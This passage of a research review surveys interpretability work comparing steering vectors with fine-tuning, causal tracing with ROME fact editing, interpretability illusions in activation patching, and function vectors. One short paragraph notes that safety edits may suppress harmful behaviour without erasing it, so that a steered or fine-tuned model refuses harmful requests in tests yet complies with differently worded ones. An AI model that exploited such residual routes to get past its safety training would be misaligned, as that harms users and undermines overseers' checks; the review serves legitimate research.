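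Chance doesn't seem to be the explanation. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained the cake models with the data in two other orders, the scores hardly changed. This is limited evidence, because most of the cake models scored poorly on every test, and scores near the bottom of a scale can't vary much. They didn't have the resources to repeat the check for the other behaviours.

Submarine models were also harder to read when trained on newly generated examples than when trained on examples adapted from existing datasets. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect, although Julian Minder and colleagues had earlier found that even a little made planted behaviours harder to detect.

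The largest drop came from distillation, in which a new model learns from the replies of one that already has the behaviour. The test used activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words. With their help, another language model identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in models distilled from them. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training also teaches the unnatural style of the training data, which the distilled models don't inherit. If so, the training was fat-handed, and part of what a steering vector captures from a fine-tuned model is a side effect of the examples' style.

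This might also help explain why the methods differ. Transcript training rewards a model for imitating everything in a reply, whereas a preference pair whose replies differ only in a mention of submarines rewards it for little besides that mention. But preference-trained models weren't consistently harder to read, so other factors must be involved.

### What a low steering score can mean

Steering and training can act on the same variable even when the score is low. Suppose the first component of an activation represents style, the second represents submarines, and 1% of conversations are about military matters. One training method adds (1, 2) in military conversations and (1, 0) in all others. Another adds (1, 2) in every conversation, but a later layer normally uses the second component only when the subject is military. The two models mention submarines equally often, and their activations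 on military prompts are identical.

| Method | Added on military prompts | Added elsewhere | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.02) |
| second | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |

Steering strongly enough with the second vector may well put a submarine into the bedtime story, while steering with the first mostly exaggerates the style. The first method would get a low score on the value check even though it sets the submarine variable to the same value whenever the variable matters. The low scores are therefore hard to interpret, and researchers would have to compare the activations of differently trained models on the military prompts. Two cake models that are each wrong 30% of the time could also be wrong about different facts.

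High scores have limits too, because Szablewski and colleagues added each vector to a model that already had the behaviour. They were exaggerating the training rather than replacing it. The studies of code names were more demanding because they steered the original model. Subtracting the submarine vector from the trained model would be a useful path check. If the model still mentioned submarines, the vector would be a by-product of training.

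The trained models agree very closely on the measured outcomes, which are how often the behaviour occurs and how rarely it leaks into other subjects. The researchers deliberately matched or limited these outcomes, and they acknowledge that other differences in behaviour probably remain.

### "The effect of fine-tuning"

An instruction such as "fine-tune the model to mention submarines" doesn't specify which examples to use, what to reward or at what stage to do it. If a steered model differs from a fine-tuned one, the comparison may have used the wrong kind of fine-tuning. Ackerman's two fine-tuned models, taken separately, would support opposite conclusions about steering and fine-tuning. A match may also hold for only some kinds of fine-tuning. For example, a persona vector that predicts the side effects of training on transcripts may not predict those of training on preferences.

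The comparison with diets could be too pessimistic. Szablewski and colleagues measured how easily their tools could detect a change, not the change's consequences. Perhaps all seven methods set the same internal variable, one that controls the preoccupation with submarines, and differ only in what else they alter, such as style. Or several different internal changes may each produce that preoccupation, with different side effects. To tell which is right, researchers would have to compare the models on many outcomes that had not been matched in advance.

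The engineer with the formal email model can do something like this without knowing which explanation is right. She could fine-tune several copies instead of one, training the first on formal letters, the second on pairs of formal and casual replies, and the third on replies from a model that is already formal. Suppose these copies make 2, 3 and 6 more arithmetic mistakes per hundred problems than the original. If the steered copy makes 4 more, it differs from the fine-tuned copies no more than they differ from each other, at least in arithmetic. If it makes 15 more, steering has probably changed something that none of her training runs did.

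## Factual recall: where a fact is located and where it can be edited

A language model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". A single fact like this is much narrower than a trait such as honesty or a preoccupation with submarines, so researchers have tried to find the exact layer that supplies it. They can also change the model's answer by editing either its activations or its weights.

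### Copying an activation from one run into another

Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal state in one run with the same part recorded from another run. For example, a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves one layer's activation, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with that activation copied in. If the model outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the copied activation probably matters for recalling where a landmark is.

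Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a variant called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual statements in three ways:

- a clean run, in which they recorded every activation
- a corrupted run, in which they added noise to the vectors for the subject's name, so that the model tended to lose the answer
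- a restored run, with the same noise but one activation copied from the clean run

The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name.

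### Writing a new fact into one matrix

To test this conclusion, they changed the weights of a single MLP. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the MLP's last matrix W as a table that takes a key k, representing the subject, and returns a value Wk, representing facts about it. To install a new value v, ROME replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C describes how keys vary in ordinary text, and including it keeps the disturbance to other facts small. Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v. The change has the same form as a rank-one LoRA change, but ROME calculates it directly.

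Suppose C is the identity matrix, the key for the Space Needle is (1, 0), and the layer's output for it is (3, 0), which leads to "Seattle". To get "Paris", the output has to be (0, 3), so the edit adds (−3, 3) whenever the key is (1, 0). It adds nothing for a subject whose key is (0, 1), but for a subject whose key is (0.6, 0.8) it adds 60% of the change, which may be enough to make the model place another landmark in Paris.

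The value v comes from an activation edit. Meng and colleagues search for a vector that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the MLP's output at the subject's last token. They also penalise changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a". *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes editing methods of this kind as first finding a vector that produces the new fact, then building it into the weights. So when the key is k, the activation edit and the weight edit give the same MLP output by construction. On a real sentence they match only approximately, because the key varies with the preceding words and ROME uses an average key over 50 short random texts.

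A model edited with ROME gave the new answer in 99.8% of cases on a standard test of fact editing. Meng and colleagues took this as support for their account of where facts are stored.

### How little tracing predicts about editing

If editing works because it changes the place where a fact is stored, it should work best in the layers where tracing locates that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, recalls. They applied ROME at nine different layers and measured the rise in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise. They then compared this score with the tracing result for the same fact and layer.

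At layer 6, ROME's usual target in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet researchers can change facts by editing layers 4 to 9.

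The last layer probably accounts for much of the 94.7%, since ROME scored above 96% at every other tested layer, leaving little variation among them for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers, and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all of these, layer choice explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

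Tracing was most informative when the editing task was designed to resemble tracing. In this version, the model was trained to give the correct answer despite noise added to the subject's name. Even then, tracing added only about 3 points, and always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

### Where a fact is and where it can be overridden

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows where the model carries a fact during a normal run, while editing shows where a change can override it. Suppose three layers add 0, 4 and 1 to the model's preference for "Seattle" over "Paris", for a total of 5. Tracing will pick out the second layer. But an edit that subtracts 8 at any of the three layers brings the total to −3, and the model answers "Paris". If the edit is in the first layer, the second layer still adds 4 towards "Seattle".

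This explanation fits the way layers add to the residual stream, although Hase and colleagues leave it as a hypothesis. They point out that later layers depend on what earlier ones supply, so it should matter where new information enters. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle MLP could store any fact. If so, edits should work in many layers, and a successful edit would not show that the fact was originally stored in the edited layer. Tracing did usefully point to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

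More recent work suggests that the layer that stores a fact may not be well defined. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on how the sentence was worded. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced the formulas and verbal descriptions of rules to layers 2 to 4 of GPT-J, and particular instances of those rules to layers 13 to 15. Fine-tuning can also move the layer where the traced effect peaks. In *Moir* (2026), the peak for one Qwen3 model shifted from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, though the paper still uses tracing to choose six layers to edit.

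Whether tracing helps to choose a layer seems to depend on the model. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work that confirms the weak correlation between tracing and editing success in further models, and uses gradients rather than tracing to choose layers. But *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, and 0.33 in another, Dream. In Dream, editing worked across a broader range of layers than the ones that mattered for recall. Poor measurement doesn't explain the lower correlation, because three different methods of locating facts agreed with one another. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits worked better in places with larger tracing effects.

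The practical benefit can be modest even where tracing helps. In a Gemma 3 model that handles images, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing layers chosen by tracing with editing the last three layers. Tracing raised a fine-grained generalisation score from 70.9 to 75.0, but the rate of successful edits hardly changed, at 95.2% against 94.8%. Someone who only wants to change a fact can try several layers and keep the best, though this won't show how the model recalls the fact.

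### A patch that opens an unused route

Copying a whole activation changes everything it represents. To find a single feature, researchers copy only the component along one direction v of length one:

h → h + (vᵀh′ − vᵀh)v

Here h and h′ are the activations in the current run and the other run. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains v until the copy makes the model behave as if the feature had changed. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a direction found this way can produce the right behaviour through a route the model doesn't normally use.

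They illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. It computes three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), then outputs the third plus twice the second. The first number varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third carries the input to the output. Suppose the input is 1 and we copy from a run where the input was 5.

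| Direction copied | Hidden numbers afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| first number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| first and second combined, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the two runs differ along the combined direction because the first number differs. Copying along that direction moves the first and second numbers by 2, so the second number becomes active and adds 4 to the output. The output is the same as if the input had changed, but the third number, which normally carries the input, is still 1.

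Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and stops after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model relies on a signal for which name came first. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in the residual stream and another inside the layer-8 MLP, which the earlier work had found unimportant for this task. The table shows how much copying along each direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

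| What they copied | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| the trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| the trained direction, minus the part that its readers ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| the whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the component that has no influence on the MLP's output, and copying the entire MLP activation slightly helps the model answer correctly. This MLP computes 3,072 internal numbers but writes only 768 to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 independent directions inside it have no effect on what it writes.

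Makelov, Lange and colleagues obtained a stronger form of the result with facts in the published 2024 version of their paper. They took 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL knew and, for each pair, trained a direction in an MLP so that copying the activation along it changed one answer to the other. This worked in many layers. Again, the effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part of each direction, and copying the whole MLP activation did almost nothing.

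### The same change in activations and in weights

Makelov and colleagues prove that for every such patch, some rank-one weight edit gives the same MLP output at the patched token. In the tiny network, changing the output weights from (0, 2, 1) to (4, 2, 1) also turns an input of 1 into an output of 5. The third number still contributes 1, and the first number, which previously had a weight of 0, now contributes 4. The activation edit and the weight edit produce the same output, and neither changes the value carried along the normal route.

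The patch and the weight edit may disagree on other inputs. If the input is 2, the patch still gives 5, but the edited weights give 10. A weight edit also acts at every token, not just the patched one. But when Makelov and colleagues replaced their patches for facts with the matching weight edits, the model's predictions hardly changed.

Makelov and colleagues also tested the link in the other direction, by searching for an activation edit of the form x − (vᵀx)v, with v of any length, that would reproduce each ordinary ROME edit. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the two kinds of edit were very similar. When they removed the part of v that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, the success score fell below 0.001. The activation edits therefore relied almost completely on variation that had no effect on the MLP's output under the original weights.

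This could explain what Hase and colleagues found. An MLP that plays no part in recalling a fact can still contain a component that identifies the subject and another that could change the answer, and a rank-one edit can connect the two. Makelov and colleagues don't consider this a fault in ROME, because an edit is supposed to alter the model. But a successful edit doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

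The same mistake is possible when comparing steering with fine-tuning. If both give "Paris" at the same rate and produce the same output from one layer, they pass the value check at that layer but may both still fail the path check.

### Illusion or genuine mechanism

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the activations real inputs produce will nearly always vary partly along directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction can also have a part that those layers ignore. Atticus Geiger also co-wrote the 2024 version of Makelov et al.'s paper.

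Wu and colleagues' main example is the third number in the tiny network, which Makelov and colleagues had presented as the genuine carrier of the input. The output depends only on the combination (0, 2, 1), and most of the direction (0, 0, 1) lies outside it. When Wu and colleagues removed that part, the patch raised the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the supposedly illusory direction, so the test favours the wrong one. Wu and colleagues expect an even larger loss if the remaining part is rescaled to length one, but both directions then give 5, so the test doesn't identify the genuine direction in this network under either convention.

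Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels "illusory" and "genuine" are artificial in the tiny network, because rotating its three hidden activations gives the illusory direction the role of the genuine one. Spirtes could similarly describe two particles with either of two sets of variables. They argue that real models are different because the rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream, and these components seem to have different functions.

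Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The MLP direction in GPT-2 Small changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components share this task, so a component that removes nearly half of the model's preference is important. The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. A direction trained and tested on the same pair of facts may amount to an instruction to output "Rome", and should not be expected to reveal how the model recalls locations. According to the 2024 version, the effect seems strongest when a direction is overfitted to a small dataset.

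If better experiments confirmed such routes, Wu and colleagues would treat them as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". This position is not unreasonable, because the MLP might contain two components that both carry the feature and normally cancel out, in which case copying only one of them would reveal a real mechanism. For example, suppose a change of input adds (1, 0) to an activation and the output depends only on the second number, so copying the whole change has no effect on the output. Copying along (1, 1)/√2 adds (0.5, 0.5) and raises the output by 0.5, while copying along (1, −1)/√2 adds (0.5, −0.5) and lowers it by 0.5.

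Makelov and colleagues consider exact cancellation unlikely to be common. They found directions with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the existence of such a direction is weak evidence about what the MLP learned in training. The disagreement matters less for comparing edits, because a patch that activates the unused route doesn't show how the model answers without intervention, even if that route is a real part of the network.

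### Evidence that a direction is the one the model uses

Makelov and colleagues recommend checking more than whether an intervention produces the right output. They suggest searching for a direction in the residual stream, which earlier components can't bypass at that token, and then checking which components write to it and which read from it. Their residual-stream direction for name order passed these checks. It clearly separated the two name orders in ordinary runs, and the attention heads that earlier work had identified as the source of the signal wrote to it. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the heads that choose the name are most sensitive.

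In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare the effect of copying part of an activation with the effect of copying all of it. Copying the whole activation involves no training, so its effect is what the network itself transmits through that place. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction, as in the example with two numbers.

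In tests on 14 models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters, DAS with its usual training objective, which keeps rewarding a more probable answer, often had a much larger effect than the whole activation. On a film-review task, it moved the answer two to nearly five times as far as the whole activation did in the six smallest models. Training it to match the effect of the whole activation instead removed most of the excess. A large effect is therefore poor evidence that a trained direction has isolated a feature.

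This may also be relevant to the choice between averaged and trained steering vectors. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that, under simplifying assumptions, copying along an average difference has no excess effect. But they tested copying rather than steering, and their figures don't apply to an added vector.

They don't think their comparison settles whether an unused route is an illusion, since that partly depends on interpretation. Other work focuses on detecting harmful cases. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that several common interventions push activations away from their normal distribution, and analysed when this is harmless. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides cases with known answers, so researchers can measure how well a detector works.

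### The old fact survives the edit

If ROME overrides a fact at a place where the model doesn't store it, the old fact should still be somewhere in the network. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues found good evidence that it is in *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026). They edited facts in three models with ROME and with MEMIT, a related method that spreads its changes over several layers. For each combination of model and method, they trained one mask to restore the old answers by setting a small share of an edited layer's weights to zero.

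The masks were trained to restore old answers, and they did so for 68% to 82% of edits they had not been trained on. Because a mask only deletes weights, it can hardly have supplied an answer such as "Seattle" for a fact outside its training. When Holmov and colleagues applied the mask before editing, the success rate of new edits fell from 98% to 38%, so the edits seem to depend on the weights it removes.

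They attribute this to an unusually strong signal from the edited layer, which later attention layers concentrate on, suppressing the old fact without erasing it. GPT-2 XL gave the original answers an average probability of 4.5% before editing, and gave the new ones 87% after ROME. The increase was much smaller in a Llama model. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) shows that the old fact is still active when certain prompts make an edited model revert to it. Switching off certain late attention heads in a Llama 3 model lowered the probability of the old answer from 57% to 36%, but raised that of the new answer only from 16% to 21%.

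ROME and MEMIT have different side effects even when both install the new answer. A single ROME edit raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 17.8 to 44.5 on average. MEMIT inserted 1,000 facts at once and raised it only to 17.9. In this model, ROME evidently affected more besides the edited fact than MEMIT did, although it barely changed the Llama model's perplexity.

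Tanyel and Ayvaz raise the same possibility for safety edits. An edit trained to remove a harmful behaviour may suppress it through a route the model doesn't normally use, leaving the original route intact. A steered copy and a fine-tuned copy of the model could then both refuse every harmful request in a test, but both comply when a differently worded request gets past the suppression.

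## State tracking and translation: whether an edit writes a value that the model uses

When an edit makes a model answer "Paris" instead of "Seattle", nobody knows what the rest of the computation should look like if the edit really changed the stored fact. Shih and colleagues avoided this problem by training models on a task whose rules they knew completely, so they could work out what a model should write next if an edit had changed its internal state.

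### A walk with a hidden bit

The task is a walk on a two-by-two grid of squares. The model receives a starting state and up to six moves, and has to report the final square and a hidden bit. The square is the visible coordinate and is easy to work out because the order of the moves doesn't affect it, whereas the hidden bit depends on the order.

In a simplified version of the rule, moving up or down doesn't change the bit, and moving sideways flips it only in the top row. Suppose the walk starts at the bottom left with the bit at 0. Going sideways and then up leads to the top right with the bit still at 0, while going up and then sideways leads to the same square with the bit at 1. A model that only counts the moves will get the square right but not the bit.

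Shih and colleagues used two rules of this kind, taken from the quaternion and dihedral groups in algebra. They used LoRA to train one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write out the state after every move, and another to give only the final state. Both copies were trained on the same moves and final answers.

### Changing the bit behind the text

To test the first copy, the researchers gave it a correct list of states up to some point in the walk. They shifted the layer-12 activation at the token for the current hidden bit by the difference between its averages for the two values of the bit. They changed only a 16-dimensional part of the activation, which they call the register. The text still showed the old bit.

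Suppose the walk has reached the top left with the bit at 0, and the edit changes the register to 1.

| Next move | Correct next bit | If the model uses the edited value | If the edit just favours writing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sideways | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| down | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The model wrote the bit that follows from the edited value 80% of the time under the quaternion rule and 91% under the dihedral rule. Similar edits to random parts of the activation, or to the part outside the register, produced that bit about 2% of the time. The original and edited states always lead to different next bits, so a model that calculates correctly and is unaffected by the edit scores zero, which is why the controls score so low.

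The table also shows why testing an edit with one next move isn't enough. If the next move is down, an edit that changes the state and an edit that favours writing 1 give the same result. Shih and colleagues therefore ran a move-swap control, in which they kept the edited state and changed the move that followed. The model's next bit matched the actual move more often than the alternative, by 57 percentage points under the quaternion rule and 68 under the dihedral rule. An edit that favoured one answer regardless of the move would have produced a gap of zero.

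The edit evidently supplies a state, to which the model then applies whatever move comes next, rather than an answer carried over from the runs that supplied the edit. An answer could carry over because, if a model was about to write 1 in the original run, its activation might contain that 1 as well as the current state. In the conflicting-continuation control, the researchers tested this by copying the state from a single real run whose next bit differed from the one that the current move required. Under the quaternion rule, the model followed the current move 80% of the time and the other run's continuation 20%. Under the dihedral rule, the split was 90% to 10%.

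Agreement was higher in Mistral-7B, at 93% and 94%. The change also persisted when Qwen wrote its own list of states. Under the dihedral rule, each of the next three bits followed the edited state about 86% of the time. Under the quaternion rule, the next bit followed it 66% of the time. These figures cover only runs in which the model had made no mistake before the edit (77% of dihedral runs and 46% of quaternion runs).

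This case also comes closer than the earlier ones to passing the path check. Under the quaternion rule, blocking one attention connection in layer 22, from the current bit to the position where the model produces the next bit, removed 94% of the effect. Restoring the connection brought the effect back. Under the dihedral rule, the effect's route was more spread out, and blocking four connections removed 69% of it.

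### A variable that training made usable

The copy trained only on final answers had no usable register. After the same edit, both it and the original Qwen model produced next bits that were no better than chance. A simple detector could read the current bit from the edited token with perfect accuracy in all three models, because the token is the bit, but only the copy trained to write out each state used that bit to compute the next state.

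Steering and fine-tuning can therefore fail to act on the same variable because one of the models doesn't have it in usable form. The original Qwen model had no working register at this token for steering to set. The two fine-tuned copies also differ from each other, although they were trained on the same moves and final answers.

Training may have built the register from something already in the original model. Under the dihedral rule, a detector could predict the *next* bit from the original model's activations with 75% accuracy, compared with 96% in the copy that writes out states. Under the quaternion rule, the detector's accuracy on the original model was barely above chance.

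### Function vectors

Researchers build most steering vectors without knowing what state the model should be in, but one kind seems to set a definite value, which is the task the model is performing. A model given ten pairs such as "dog" and "perro" will usually translate an eleventh word. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the attention heads (units that each copy information between tokens) that pass on the task in such prompts.

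To find the heads, the researchers shuffled the answers so that "dog" might be paired with "gato", then inserted each head's average output from correctly paired prompts. They kept the heads that did most to restore the right answer and added up their average outputs to get the function vector for that task.

When the prompt contained no examples, adding function vectors to GPT-J raised its accuracy across six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. These figures count only words that the model handled correctly when given ten examples. Adding the average activation of a whole layer raised accuracy only to 9.5%. The vector for finding opposites also worked in the middle of ordinary sentences. Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector triggers a procedure that the model already has, much as a line of code can call a function defined elsewhere.

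Shih and colleagues built function vectors to flip the hidden bit under the quaternion rule. On new examples, these vectors produced the intended next bit 64% of the time, compared with 80% for the register edit. Only 5.7% to 13.4% of their squared length lay in the register. They conclude that function vectors don't write directly to the register they had found, but say later layers might convert the vector into a register value.

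The two edits may overlap more than this suggests. The function vector's change was 2.19 times as large as the register edit, and the median cosine similarity between them was 0.254. Multiplying these numbers shows that the function vector's component along the register edit is roughly 56% as long as that edit. Since the register edit covers the full distance between the averages for 0 and 1, 56% of it would go slightly past the midpoint, which might be enough to flip the bit in some examples. Removing this component from the function vector and testing what remains would show how much the component contributes.

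The 64% is also modest. Under the quaternion rule, every move has an inverse that leads to the same square with the opposite bit, so if all the moves are equally common, an edit that always favoured writing 1 would be right half the time. The function vector did better than that, so its effect probably depends partly on the move, but much less than the register edit's does.

### Tense and translation at natural scale

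Ordinary language tasks have no known rule for what an edited state should produce, so Shih and colleagues tested the weaker claim that function vectors recreate the activation a model naturally has when it performs the task. If so, copying that activation into the model should also work, and the vector should still work when scaled down to the size of the natural activation change.

They tested Qwen2.5-7B on changing verbs from present to past tense and Llama-3.1-8B on translating from English to Spanish. Each model received 64 test prompts, each containing ten examples with shuffled answers. For each test prompt, a matching prompt with correct answers supplied the natural activations. They measured how much each edit raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. For reference, they patched in the correct prompt's activations at the last token in every remaining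 layer, which made both models prefer the right answer every time.

| Edit at the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| natural activations at all remaining layers (reference) | 100% | 100% |
| natural activation at one layer | 1% | −2% |
| function vector at working strength | 54% | 82% |
| function vector at natural size | 1% | 2% |
| natural change, stretched to the vector's length | 61% | −10% |
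| another task's function vector, same length | 67% | −3% |
| random direction, same length | 18% | −32% |

Both predictions failed. The natural activation had almost no effect at a single layer. The function vectors worked only at 77 and 26 times the length of the median natural change, so they don't put the model in the state that a correct prompt produces at that layer.

The vectors might still recreate a state that normally appears later. The researchers added them after layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama, but the heads that supplied them appear to be in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama. If so, little information about the task has reached the last token of a correct prompt by layer 7 or 8, and copying that token's activation would be unlikely to help. The edits were also large, at 15 times the heads' average output in Qwen and 10 times in Llama.

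Shih and colleagues also added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the model had turned the vector into a separate task state by then, the effect should have survived. For all 14 vectors they tested this way, the effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector at layer 22 or later in Qwen, or layer 18 or later in Llama. At those depths, unrelated vectors of the same size could also affect the answer. The results therefore show no sign that the vector quickly starts a process that continues without it. But later layers might use the vector itself as the task state, in which case subtracting it early would remove the state too.

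The effect was also more specific in Llama, where only the translation vector clearly helped. In Qwen, a vector for another task restored the past tense at least as well as the past-tense vector did, so it is hard to argue that the past-tense vector works by setting the task to "past tense". Perhaps adding any of several large vectors makes Qwen rely less on the misleading examples. Size isn't the whole explanation, though, because a random direction had a much smaller effect.

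The vectors also don't seem to carry a general instruction to give the correct answer. When the researchers used two arbitrary labels as answers and swapped which one was correct, the unedited models mostly followed the swap. The vectors' effect did not reverse, and part of it stayed attached to the same label.

The table covers one task and one layer for each model, which the researchers chose because steering worked well there. The difference between the Qwen and Llama results could therefore come from the difference between the verb and translation tasks. Copying the last token's activation also leaves the misleading examples in place at earlier tokens. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the task state could be at other tokens, spread over several activations, or built in later layers.

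In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested function vectors on 12 tasks in six models. The past-tense vectors worked for 82% to 98% of verbs, depending on the model. Nadaf also converted the unsteered models' activations at each layer into token scores to check whether they contained the right answer. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though this method couldn't find the answer at any layer. A more flexible detector found it in only five of those ten. These results would be easier to explain if the vector represents an instruction such as "use the past tense" rather than a word such as "walked".

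On tasks of this kind, steering worked equally well in Mistral, Llama and Gemma. It made the answer readable in Mistral's later layers but hardly changed what was readable in Llama or Gemma. Steering vectors built the same way may therefore work through different mechanisms in different models.

### Readable values with little effect

The hidden bit was perfectly readable in two models that did not use it. Researchers have also found readable but unused information in models not trained on an artificial task.

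Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. The three main models then chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain their answers, the models rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the computation that produces the explanation still uses the expert's choice.

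Detectors could read the expert's choice from the activations, accounting for 94% to 97% of the relevant variation. Eftekharizadeh then either removed the activation's component along the readable direction or replaced it with the component from a run in which the expert chose another option. These edits have no strength setting, so they can't become too large the way the function vectors did.

The edit's largest effect on the start of the explanation, in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, was 0.28% of the effect of changing the expert's choice in the prompt. Most of that effect wasn't specific to the choice, since a direction fitted by the same procedure with the options scrambled reproduced 61% to 76% of it. Comparing the edit only with random directions that matched the usual spread of activations would not have revealed this.

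A fourth model, with 1 billion parameters, passed the specificity test when the component was swapped. However, the genuine edit was about 3 times as large as one control and 12 times as large as the other, so it may have had a greater effect only because it was larger. Eftekharizadeh says the failures leave the question open, since the model could use the expert's choice at another position or in a form that a single direction doesn't capture. The sentence about the expert also stayed in the prompt, where the model could still read it.

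The best direction for reading a property isn't necessarily the best one for changing it. Suppose positive reviews raise two components of an activation equally, but the second also varies with review length. A good detector of positive reviews will rely mostly on the first component, so an edit along the detector's direction will barely change the second, even though later layers may use both.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) predicted that steering would favour directions nearer the average difference between two classes of text. They tested this for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, using directions that ranged from one designed to separate the classes to the average difference itself. They adjusted each edit to have the same side effect on unrelated text. The results supported the prediction in 59 of 60 combinations of model,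 layer and property.

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) followed six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, through training. A detector could read the target variable almost perfectly by step 1,000 of 143,000. Yet adding the detector's direction to the activations had no more effect than adding a random one in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, the detector's direction pushed the answer the wrong way. Stronger edits along the ineffective directions didn't help.

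Xun describes causal influence as lagging behind readability, but there is little sign that it catches up. The only clearly helpful result came at step 8,000 in the largest model and was gone by step 16,000. The tasks were simple and artificial, and a replication on two OLMo-2 models was weak. Given what Sadeghi and Becker found, average differences might have steered these models better than the detectors' directions did.

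She, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* that a steering vector for anger had no noticeable effect on a model called CrystalCoder until about 68% of the way through training, although the model could already express anger when prompted to. Fine-tuning the model before that point might well have made its output angrier, even though steering could not.

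Adding a readable direction can also change a model's output. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding a direction that separates two languages reliably changes the language a model writes in. The best layer for adding it varies between models and language pairs. Removing the direction doesn't completely erase the model's information about language, so the direction seems to be one usable part of a broader representation.

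### Giving both models the same next step

Shih and colleagues distinguish three claims about an edit. The first is that it directly changes the output, as a vector added after the last layer does. The second is that it changes what later layers compute. The third is that it changes a state, which requires the model to use the new value correctly in later operations. To test the third claim, researchers write a value, vary what comes next, and check whether each result is correct for that value.

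An edit of any size meets this standard if the model uses the result correctly under different operations, so even a very long vector could change a state. But nobody has shown that the tense and translation vectors do this, and their failure at natural size is a reason to doubt it.

*Hidden APIs in Language Models* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar standard without needing to know the state variable in advance. The researchers record an internal state before choosing the next request, then compare states by how the model responds to various requests, such as to compare, check or update something in the prompt. Two states count as different if they lead to different responses later, even if they give the same answer now.

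In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B, a single code for the state described these responses more compactly than a separate code for each kind of request. This suggests that several later computations use the same internal state. The method identified the type of wiring in 14 of 16 small models whose internal wiring was known. But it wrongly found a shared state in one of the 12 models that had none, and its results hold only for the kinds of request tested.

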